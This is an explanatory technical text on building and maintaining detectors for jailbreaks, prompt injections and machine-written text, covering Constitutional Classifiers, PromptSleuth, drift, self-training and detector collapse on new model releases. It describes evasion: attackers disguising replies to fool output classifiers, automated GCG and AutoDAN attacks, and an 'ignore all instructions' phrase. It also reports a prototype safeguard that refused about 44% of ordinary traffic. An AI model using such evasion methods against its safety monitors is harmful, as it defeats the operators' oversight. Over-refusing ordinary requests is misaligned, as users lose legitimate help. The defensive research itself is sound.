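If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8. Together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many as W. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the first scores come from the pretrained encoder unchanged.

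LoRA saves more memory than computation. Training still has to propagate the error back through the layers, but the widely used Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains, and LoRA trains far fewer weights. After training, the team can add BA to W so that the detector runs as fast as the original. The team can also store BA separately and remove it to get the original model back.

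Unlike a new head, LoRA changes the embedding, so it can add features that the original lacked, although the low rank limits how much each layer can change. As with full fine-tuning, stored embeddings go out of date, and training on new examples alone can cause forgetting. Jacob and colleagues used LoRA for their models with a billion or more parameters and trained all the weights of the smaller ones.

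### Training data generated from a written policy

A large detector needs many labelled examples, and a team facing a new threat has few. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote questions covering the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then had models translate and paraphrase the texts, wrap them in known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. To block a new threat, the team edits the list, generates new data and retrains the detector.

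The researchers fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. One checked the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply at every token, as the later probes do. The reply classifier's training loss summed the classification errors over all tokens and added the usual next-token prediction loss. This added term acts as a regulariser, discouraging updates that would damage the model's general command of language.

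In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers in place. The tests included jailbreak techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. However, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false flags, which may somewhat overstate the classifiers' effectiveness. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

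Most of the 23.7% increase in computing costs came from long inputs. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the input classifier handled 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed.

The same work is better known for its test of a different system, a prototype that people attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a domain. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The practical version went through only automated tests. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

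These are early results, and Anthropic has since replaced the design. Attackers learned to disguise replies so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt, and retraining that classifier would not have let it see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead uses a single classifier that sees the prompt and the reply together. Anthropic's researchers found that their standard input classifier already judged the two together well without special training, which is the kind of flexibility supporters of large detectors hope for.

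The single classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities in it about half as often as in the older design, where they found 13 in 695,000 attempts, though the difference could be chance. The later cascade with a probe uses 3.5% as much compute as the older design.

### Size and data at strict false positive rates

Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned models of five sizes as classifiers, using the same amount of data for each. At a fixed false positive rate, the larger models consistently caught more jailbreaks. More training data and more varied rewording of the examples also helped.

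Jacob and colleagues published more detailed numbers for detecting prompt injections. Their training and test texts came from different datasets and used different phrases to introduce the injected instructions, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising "ignore all instructions". The first two rows below show public detectors from other developers, and the rest show models that Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned.

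| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR | Attacks caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 279 million | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 184 million | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
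| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The largest model did best by a wide margin, but size doesn't explain all the differences between detectors. FLAN-T5-base caught more attacks at 1% FPR than a model in the same family with over three times as many parameters. InjecGuard and the DeBERTa detector share the same pretrained base, so the gap between 20.4% and 43.2% comes from how their developers trained them, and Jacob and colleagues credit their choice of data. Adding ordinary chatbot conversations to the training set greatly reduced false flags on chat, but at the strictest threshold it cut the share of attacks caught in application traffic from 70.9% to 53.7%.

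Large models may also need fewer labels. After training on only 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B caught 62.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, more than DeBERTa caught after training on 20,000. This weakens the argument that a team with few labels should train only a small head. Jacob and colleagues found that large fine-tuned detectors beat small fine-tuned ones, but they didn't test a head on a frozen encoder, so their results don't show how much of the advantage a head on Llama's original features would have kept.

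The absolute rates are probably a little optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. They did this for every detector, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Even with this advantage, the best detector missed about a third of attacks at 0.1% FPR.

### Prompting a model with the rules

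A prompted detector is a general-purpose LLM that receives the moderation rules, the text to judge and a request for a verdict. When Meta began to allow posts it had previously forbidden, a team with a prompted detector could have rewritten the affected rules in its prompt the same day, without collecting training labels or retraining a model. It would still have needed some labelled posts to check that the model applied the new wording as intended.

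Early evidence favoured fine-tuning over prompting. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions alone, with a request to reason first, or with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Fine-tuning also let the researchers fix specific weaknesses that testers found. But that comparison dates from January 2025, and prompted models have improved since. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about as well as the best probe.

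In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) argue that prompting suits the detection of prompt injections because attackers can vary the wording endlessly, but their aim is always to add a task that the application isn't supposed to do. Their detector asks an LLM to summarise each task in the developer's instructions in two to five words, such as "manage e-mail", and to do the same for the user's input. The LLM then labels each pair of tasks as related or unrelated. If a requested task is unrelated to the application's purpose, the detector flags the input. The developer's instructions serve as the detector's policy, so adding a sentence that permits calendar tasks makes the detector allow them too.

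The most informative test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers had built for agents that use tools. With GPT-5-mini, PromptSleuth missed 3.4% of the attacks. DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector that made no errors on its own benchmark, missed 49%. But PromptSleuth also flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs, compared with 0.01% for DataSentinel, so a lower threshold for DataSentinel might have closed some of the gap.

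Wang and colleagues report an even larger advantage on a benchmark they made themselves, but those numbers are harder to trust. They give DataSentinel an overall miss rate of 67% but rates of 0%, 55% and 28% on the benchmark's three difficulty levels, and an overall rate can't be higher than every rate it combines.

The method can also miss an injected task that resembles the permitted one. If the user wants the cheapest hotel and an attacker injects a request for the most expensive, both tasks are hotel bookings. Wang and colleagues suggest stating the application's limits more precisely, but no developer can list every harmful variation in advance.

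### Newer models as detectors of machine text

If a prompted detector's ability comes from the model's general training, switching to a better model should improve detection. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 LLMs from three generations. Each model wrote 1,000 short texts to match 1,000 human-written ones. Every model then judged all 16,000 texts with the same prompt, which asked whether a human or a machine wrote the text and why.

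| Release of the detecting models | Mean F1 | Human texts wrongly flagged | Texts by 2026 models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 (2 models) | 22.8% | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| 2024 to 2025 (5 models) | 52.5% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| 2026 (8 models) | 93.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% |

The oldest models classified almost everything as human. The middle generation caught more machine text but wrongly flagged over a third of the human texts. The 2026 models did much better on both counts without being fine-tuned for the task. Upgrading to the newest generation therefore brought the kind of gain that would require a team using a trained classifier to collect labels.

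Text generators improve at the same time as detectors. The 2026 detectors missed 6.1% of texts by 2024–2025 models and 13.4% of texts by models of their own generation. Mean F1 also varied within the newest group, from about 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 to 99.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Yuan and colleagues found that models don't consistently recognise their own writing better than other models' writing, so a team doesn't need access to the model it suspects of writing a text.

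An average FPR of 3.6% is still high for accusing people of using a chatbot. If 1,000 human-written conference papers resembled the test texts, a typical 2026 model would wrongly flag about 36 of them. The models answered only "human" or "machine", so an operator can't raise a threshold to reduce false positives. Asking the models for a score could help, but the operator would then have to calibrate it, as with any other detector.

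The human texts also came from a public dataset released in 2024, which some newer models may have been trained on. The study didn't include a fine-tuned detector, so it can't show whether prompting has overtaken fine-tuning at detecting machine text. It does show that conclusions about prompted detectors based on models from 2023 or 2024 are out of date.

### Price, vendor changes and unfamiliar attacks

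Price is the most obvious objection to prompted detectors. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens in 2025. One verdict costs $0.00045 if the policy and the text to judge total 1,000 tokens and the reply is 100. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would pay $4,500 daily, and more if the model reasons at length before answering. Delay can matter as much. PromptSleuth took an average of 1.8 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini, which is too long to hold back a chatbot's reply.

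The usual way to reduce this cost is to put the large detector behind a cheap one in a cascade. If only 5.5% of requests reach the LLM, as in Anthropic's production system, the bill in this example falls to about $250 a day. The savings depend on the cheap detector's accuracy, because any attack it misses never reaches the LLM.

A second objection is that the vendor controls the model. On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, PromptSleuth wrongly flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs with GPT-4.1-mini and fewer than 0.1% with GPT-5-mini. In a smaller test on 100 inputs, GPT-4.1-mini made no mistakes, while the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of attacks. Small edits to the prompt can also increase errors. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to explain its reasoning, its miss rate rose from zero to about 15%.

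Newer models aren't always safer replacements. In Yuan and colleagues' study, moving from the first generation to the second would have nearly tripled the false positives on human writing. But a team may not be able to keep an old version. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out many early models because vendors had withdrawn them.

Supporters of prompted detectors can answer that an open-weight model on the team's own servers changes only when the team decides. With a vendor's model, the team can rerun a labelled test set before each switch to a new version. A frozen encoder can also change if the team rents it through a vendor's service, so the objection applies to rented models in general.

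A different objection to fine-tuned detectors is that they may memorise the style of known attacks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small open language model, on a dataset of prompt injections and report an F1 of 0.985. They write that its performance fell sharply on new styles of attack but give no figure. The 0.985 comes from test examples similar to the training ones, so it is little evidence of how the detector would perform under drift.

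Their numerical evidence of brittleness comes from another experiment, apparently with a fine-tuned version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter detector from Meta. Before fine-tuning, the detector missed 59% of the attacks in their dataset. Afterwards it made no errors on that dataset but missed 85 of 100 attacks when they changed the content and kept the structure of the task.

That failure is serious, but it involved a small model trained on a narrow set of examples. Llama 3.1 8B still caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when Jacob and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar datasets and phrases, and Sharma and colleagues' classifiers remained effective against jailbreak techniques missing from their training data. Both teams had trained on more varied examples. Wang and colleagues also tested logistic regression and another simple classifier, which had F1 scores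 above 0.93 on known attacks. They report no results for these classifiers on the altered attacks, so their experiments don't show that a smaller classifier would have done better.

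## How accuracy falls as users, attackers and text generators change

How often a team should update a classifier depends on how its accuracy falls. If accuracy drops a little each month, frequent retraining can keep up, which favours a small head on a frozen encoder because it takes less compute to retrain. If accuracy holds for a year and then collapses in a day, monthly retraining will probably come too late, whether the team retrains the head or the whole transformer. Researchers have found both patterns. Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared in 2023 changed slowly, while detectors of machine-written text have failed abruptly when a vendor released a new model.

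### A jailbreak detector over nine months

Piet and colleagues tracked jailbreak detection over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand. The other 3,000 are simulated because companies keep their users' prompts private.

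The simulation uses archived copies of JailbreakChat, where visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices who pick popular jailbreaks, so a jailbreak's chance of being drawn was proportional to its net votes. The rest imitated experienced users who follow trends, so the chance was proportional to how fast its net votes were rising. The researchers paired each jailbreak with its own harmful question so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the questions.

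A detector made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on the first month of data became less accurate when left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of attacks it missed rose more than 25-fold over nine months, from 0.2% to 5.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points a month.

Real drift was probably less smooth than in the simulation, which fills the gaps between archived vote counts with straight lines. The simulation's 3,000 prompts use only 74 different exploits, about 40 times each, so an exploit that the detector learned in March could come back word for word in June with a new question at the end. The data also leave out automated attacks, attacks spread over several turns, and attackers who know about the detector. Chatbots and jailbreaks have changed a lot since 2023, so 0.6 points a month is a poor forecast for a detector running today. The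 comparisons between ways of retraining are more useful, because they all used the same prompts.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand is too expensive for weekly updates, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. People labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set as though the labels were correct. They then trained a new detector on the whole set. For comparison, they retrained detectors on the true labels.

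| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | FPR | Caught with no retraining | Caught with self-labels | Caught with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With a month of human labels to start from, self-training did as well as having people label every prompt. Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly in that case, and both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month. With only a week of human labels, self-training helped much less, and the benefit disappeared as the gaps between updates grew. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, the detector that started from one week of data caught fewer jailbreaks when it was retrained weekly on its own labels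 (97.5%) than when it was not retrained (98.0%).

The retraining schedule hardly mattered when people supplied the labels. A detector retrained on those labels every two months still caught 99.6% of jailbreaks. Frequent updates helped mainly when the detector labelled its own training data, because over a long gap the jailbreaks changed too much for it to label them correctly. For this dataset, a team would have gained more from a good initial set of labels than from retraining more often.

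The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. This is a common way to choose examples for human reviewers, who can correct the detector where it is weakest. It works badly when the detector labels the examples itself, because these are the ones it is most likely to label wrongly. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the data, 97.8% when retrained on the most uncertain half, and 96.8% when retrained on the most uncertain tenth, compared with 98.0% when never retrained.

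Piet and colleagues repeated only the main experiment, the first row of the table, with ten random seeds, and the unchanged detector's result had a margin of about 2 points either way. The other results come from single runs, so a one-point difference between two of them may be due to chance.

### When self-training reinforces errors

Self-training gives the detector no outside information about whether its labels are right. The gradient on the head's sum is still s − y, but y is now the detector's own label, so training pushes each text's score further from the boundary on the side where it already was. A jailbreak that scores 0.9 gets the label 1 and its score rises, while one that scores 0.2 gets the label 0 and its score falls.

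Retraining a detector on its own labels can still help if new attacks share features with old ones. Suppose a detector has learned that prompts with feature A, an order to play a character without rules, are jailbreaks. It applies the logistic function to 4A − 2, where A is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and flags scores above 0.5. A prompt with feature A scores 0.88. Attackers then start adding feature B, a claim to be testing the system. Prompts with both features also score 0.88, so the detector labels them as jailbreaks. Retraining on those labels gives B a positive weight. If the sum becomes 3A + 3B − 2, a prompt with B alone scores 0.73, and the detector catches a kind of attack that no one has labelled.

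If prompts with B alone had arrived first, they would have scored 0.12 and entered the training set labeled harmless. Retraining would then have given B a negative weight, making later attacks with B harder to catch. Self-training therefore needs a period when old and new features appear together, which gradual drift usually provides.

Toxic comments can drift in both ways. A moderation classifier retrained on its own labels may learn a coded slur from comments that also contain ordinary insults, but if users put the slur in otherwise mild comments from the start, the classifier will learn to ignore it. Concept drift is worse, because the classifier's own labels can only reflect the old rule. After Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025, a self-trained classifier would have kept flagging posts that the new rules allowed, and retraining would have made it more confident about them.

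The share of attacks in the traffic also affects how many of the detector's "jailbreak" labels are wrong. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the prompts in the 2023 dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 99.7%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks and correctly label about 3,890 real ones, so only 0.5% of its "jailbreak" examples would be wrong. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the same error rates give about 999 false examples and 997 true ones per million requests. Half of the new "jailbreak" examples would then be harmless prompts, and the next detector would learn to flag more prompts like them. A team could avoid most of this damage by having people review the flagged prompts, about 2,000 per million requests, but the reviewers would still miss attacks that the detector labels as harmless.

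### Self-training with a frozen encoder

To reduce training costs, Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classification head on a frozen Llama 3B model, and with TinyLlama, which is about a third of that size. All the figures below are shares of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate, with a month of human labels at the start and weekly retraining.

| Detector | No retraining | Self-labels | Human labels |
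|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3B | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Head on frozen Llama 3B | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The head on the frozen model did as well as the fine-tuned detector when it was retrained on human labels, so the embeddings already contained the information needed to recognise nine months of new jailbreaks. Retraining the head on its own labels gave slightly worse results than not retraining it.

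Piet and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the weights of the whole model helps small detectors adapt to drift. Their evidence is weak, because the head's loss and TinyLlama's gain are each about one point, from single runs. The appendix also describes TinyLlama's training as fitting small added modules while preserving the base model, which is closer to LoRA than to full fine-tuning. The gap between training on self-labels and on human labels is larger, at 4 to 5 points for both small detectors. A team that freezes its encoder to save computation should probably put some of the savings into human labels.

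### Attacks unlike anything in the training data

The slow drift of 2023 came from attacks that people wrote and shared. Piet and colleagues also tested a more abrupt change by giving their self-trained detector prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods, absent from its training data, that search for text that will make a model comply. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, the detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. Weekly retraining had kept it accurate on familiar kinds of jailbreak but gave it little protection against a new kind. Self-training on those prompts would have labelled most of them harmless.

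The researchers built a second system, which they call active monitoring, to find such attacks by their effects. It runs after the chatbot has replied:

1. OpenAI's moderation service checks whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the check stops there.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the reusable exploit from the harmful question.
3. The system combines the exploit with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral-7B, another open language model.
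4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

An ordinary prompt that gets one harmful reply should fail the last step, because it won't unlock answers to unrelated questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 79% of the effective GCG attacks and 51% of the effective AutoDAN attacks. It caught 95.9% of the 2023 jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, fewer than the self-trained detector caught.

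Active monitoring is more useful for finding new attacks for people to label than for blocking them, because it acts too late to stop the first harmful reply and requires up to ten extra answers for each suspicious prompt. Once analysts have confirmed a few dozen examples, a team can add them to the training set and retrain a head or a whole transformer. Until then, retraining more often doesn't help, because the team doesn't know what to train the detector on.

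### When a vendor releases a new text generator

Detectors of machine-written text can lose accuracy just as suddenly without an attacker. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this with 23 LLM versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced scientific abstracts to bullet points, then expanded the points into new abstracts. The originals date from 2009 to 2018, before any of these models existed.

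The detectors were fully fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 125 million parameters. Each detector trained on 3,164 human abstracts and one machine rewrite of each abstract, and the test used 791 other papers. The thresholds gave an FPR of 1% on separate human abstracts. This setup favoured the detectors because they trained on the same kind of text they were tested on. Four public detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno did not retrain missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from each version.

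Nakajima and Mizuno compared four ways of maintaining a detector:

- **Train on the version it will judge.** The median detector caught 99.9% of rewrites.
- **Train on that version and all earlier ones from the same vendor.** The median was 99.3%.
- **Train on the vendor's earlier versions only.** This is the position of a team on the day of a new release. For 18 of the 20 versions with predecessors, the detectors caught at least 85.5% of rewrites, with a median of 95.4%. They caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.
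- **Train on the vendor's earliest version and never update.** A detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. One trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8.

A detector's age predicted its accuracy poorly. Qwen3.8 came out almost two years after Qwen2.5, while GPT-5 came out less than four months after GPT-4.1. Llama 4 has a different architecture from Llama 3.3, yet a detector trained on the earlier Llama versions caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites. The same approach failed almost completely on Meta's next model in the study.

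Moving the threshold would not have been enough. At a false positive rate of 5%, detectors trained on earlier versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's, while flagging five times as many human abstracts. Fine-tuned transformers weren't alone in failing, since a simple detector based on how often each word appears in human and machine sentences caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test a head on a frozen encoder, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

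Training on the new version restored detection. Detectors trained on GPT-5 caught 100.0% of its rewrites, and those trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. A team can get this training data much more easily than examples of a new jailbreak, because it can ask the new model to rewrite human texts on the day of release and already knows the correct label for every result. A team that retrains once a month would wait about 15 days on average after a release, and until then it could miss three-quarters of the texts by a model like GPT-5.

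Retraining works less well when people use a model for lighter editing. In a smaller experiment, Nakajima and Mizuno asked the models to improve the clarity and coherence of 500 abstracts. Even detectors trained on the right version caught a median of only 75.9% of the edited abstracts, compared with 97.3% of the two-step rewrites with the same number of abstracts. The experiments used abstracts from a single journal, so the rates may differ for essays, reviews or posts.

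### Failures on older generators and the role of vocabulary

A detector can also fail on text from older models. Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models from the same vendor. In 41 pairs, a detector trained on the newer version missed most of the older one's rewrites, and in 47 pairs, a detector trained on the older version missed most of the newer one's. Each detector trained on a newer version started from the pretrained RoBERTa and never trained on the older text, so forgetting did not cause its failures on that text. A team that replaces its training data at every model release will get the same result, while texts written with older models continue to circulate.

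Detectors sometimes transferred better between vendors than between model generations. A detector trained on output from OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which dates from about the same time. But a detector trained on GPT-4 output caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4.

Word choice accounts for much of this pattern. In a sample of 40 papers, Llama 4 Maverick used "we" less often than the original in 28 of its rewrites, while GPT-5 did so in 7. Llama also used "our" more often in 21 rewrites, and GPT-5 in 8. The word patterns a detector learns from one model's text may be rare in another's.

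Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference between two versions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They counted how often each word appeared in all of a version's rewrites and divided by the total, which gives a distribution P for one version and Q for the other. With M as the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all words. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and distributions with no words in common have a divergence of 1. Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". One uses "show" 75% of the time and the other 25%, so M is 50% for each word. Each sum is then 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19, so the divergence is also about 0.19.

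For each of the 253 pairs of versions, the researchers compared this divergence with the average share of rewrites that the two detectors caught when each judged the other version. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a larger divergence always went with worse detection. It was still −0.80 after they adjusted for the time between releases, the vendor and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, which caused the collapses, were the two models farthest in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

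A team could calculate the divergence as soon as it has a sample of the new model's writing, without training a detector or waiting for mistakes. But the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict that a detector will handle a newer model better than an older one. Nakajima and Mizuno propose it as a possible early signal, but no one has yet shown that it can predict the next collapse.

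### Covering every generator at once

The false positive rate (FPR) rises if a team tries to avoid these failures by keeping a separate detector for every version and flagging any text that at least one detector flags. If 23 detectors each had an FPR of 1% and made their errors independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%, of human texts.

Together, the 23 detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each detector wrongly flags about 1%, so the combined rate would have been 1% if they had all flagged the same abstracts and 23% if no two had flagged the same one. The errors were not independent, because some human abstracts resemble machine writing in general and set off several detectors. On average, each wrongly flagged abstract set off about two.

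Nakajima and Mizuno also calibrated the 23 detectors as a single screen, with a stricter common threshold. Their alternative was a pooled detector, one RoBERTa trained on a mixture of rewrites by all 23 versions.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | GPT-4 rewrites caught | Qwen2.5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
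| 23 detectors, calibrated together | 1.1% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 66.2% |

At a similar false positive rate, the separate detectors did better than the pooled one, but using them means running 23 transformers on every text. The pooled detector missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It had trained on only about 138 Muse-Glimmer rewrites, because its 3,164 machine texts were spread over all the versions.

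A lack of examples doesn't fully explain the failure. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a pooled detector on all the available rewrites, it missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how they split the papers. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites alone missed 2.6%. Some of the pooled detectors failed on most of the versions they had trained on, so the training settings may also have been unsuitable for the larger dataset. A larger transformer or better settings might close the gap, but the researchers didn't test that.

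Commercial detectors have the same trade-off between wrongly flagging human text and missing machine text. Pangram, which the NeurIPS conference used to screen one of its tracks in 2026, wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human-written. The share it missed had no clear relation to the models' release dates. It varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, so the same screening policy would catch model use by researchers in some fields more often than in others.

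These results come from version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on 30 September 2026. Pangram has not published that version's training data, so it is unclear whether it was trained on GPT-5 but not yet on Muse-Glimmer. It also missed some rewrites because its threshold was strict enough to keep the false positive rate very low. There is therefore much less reason to suspect a false alarm when Pangram flags an author than when the 23 separate detectors do, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the author did not use the newest model.

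### Whether newer text is harder to detect

Other studies give little support for the idea that machine text gets harder to detect as models improve, though the collapses on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer could suggest it. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran eight detectors on EvoBench, a benchmark of texts from successive versions of the same models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For seven of the detectors, AUROC changed by at most 0.11 between versions of a model. The AUROC of the eighth, an old OpenAI detector trained on GPT-2 text, changed by 0.55 on Gemini.

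These numbers are less reassuring than they look, since they don't include the TPR at a strict threshold and most of the detectors were mediocre from the start. Liu and colleagues built a detector that uses a small language model to measure how predictable each word is, then looks for recurring patterns in the resulting sequence. When trained on all their data, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on new texts by the generators in its training set, but on EvoBench its average for each of the four model families was between 0.74 and 0.82.

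New generators can't fully explain that drop. The training data included GPT-4 text, but the detector's AUROC for GPT-4 still fell from 0.99 on its own test set to 0.80 on EvoBench. The topics, prompts and human texts also differ between the two datasets. A team may therefore lose more accuracy by moving a detector to a new kind of writing than it would from a minor update to the generator.

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) compared detection accuracy across generators' release dates. They trained two detectors to find machine-written passages inside partly human texts in English and Russian. One detector's F1 was 0.11 higher for each year later that the generator was released, so newer models seemed easier to detect. The other detector showed no significant trend.

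Tolstykh and colleagues warn against reading this as a benefit of newer models. The oldest generators in their test were small open models that were rare in the training data, while the newest included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were common in it. They conclude that a generator's recency does not appear to be what makes its text hard to detect in their data. A proper test would compare models of similar size and openness across release dates, which their test set doesn't allow. Human editing had a clearer effect, making both detectors worse at locating machine-written passages.

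In another experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues removed every model in a family from a classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on text from a model in that family. At a 1% false positive rate, the removal changed the share of texts detected from 93.4% to 93.2% for a Llama model, from 85.9% to 84.6% for a Mistral model and from 94.1% to 94.7% for a DeepSeek model. The classifier could detect text from an unfamiliar vendor's model because it had trained on text from many other vendors' models. The DeepSeek test was especially easy because that model is a retrained version of Qwen, and other Qwen models remained in the training data.

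This fits Nakajima and Mizuno's finding that detectors often transfer between models of the same period. It doesn't show that variety protects a detector from the next generation, because the training data still included models from the same period as the ones left out. Nakajima and Mizuno's pooled detectors test that better. A detector trained on all 22 versions released before Muse-Glimmer caught 42.5% of its rewrites, compared with 3.8% for one trained only on Meta's models. For GPT-5, variety made almost no difference. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three vendors caught 26.7% of its rewrites, and one trained only on OpenAI's caught 26.6%.

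## What happens when the encoder is replaced

The failures on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer came from new kinds of text. Replacing the encoder can also make a classifier fail on text that hasn't changed.

### Why an old head fails on new embeddings

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of two numbers. A jailbreak has the embedding (2, 1), a harmless prompt has (−2, 1), and the head has weights w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The head's sums are 2 and −2, so its scores are 0.88 and 0.12. A new encoder produces the same embeddings rotated by 90 degrees, so (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) becomes (−1, −2). The old head uses only the first number, which is now −1 for both prompts, so it gives both a score of 0.27.

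The embeddings have lost no information, and also rotating the weights, to Rw = (0, 1), restores the sums 2 and −2. The team can do this without knowing the rotation R. If it re-encodes its labelled texts and refits a ridge regression, the running sums A and c become RARᵀ and Rc, and the solution is exactly Rw.

A smaller rotation does less damage, but it can still push a jailbreak's score below the threshold. If the new encoder rotates the embeddings by 30 degrees, the old head's sums become 1.23 and −2.23. The gap between the two prompts shrinks from 4 to 3.46, or by a factor of cos 30°. The jailbreak's score falls from 0.88 to 0.77, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would now miss it. AUROC would not reflect this failure, because the jailbreak still ranks higher than the other prompt.

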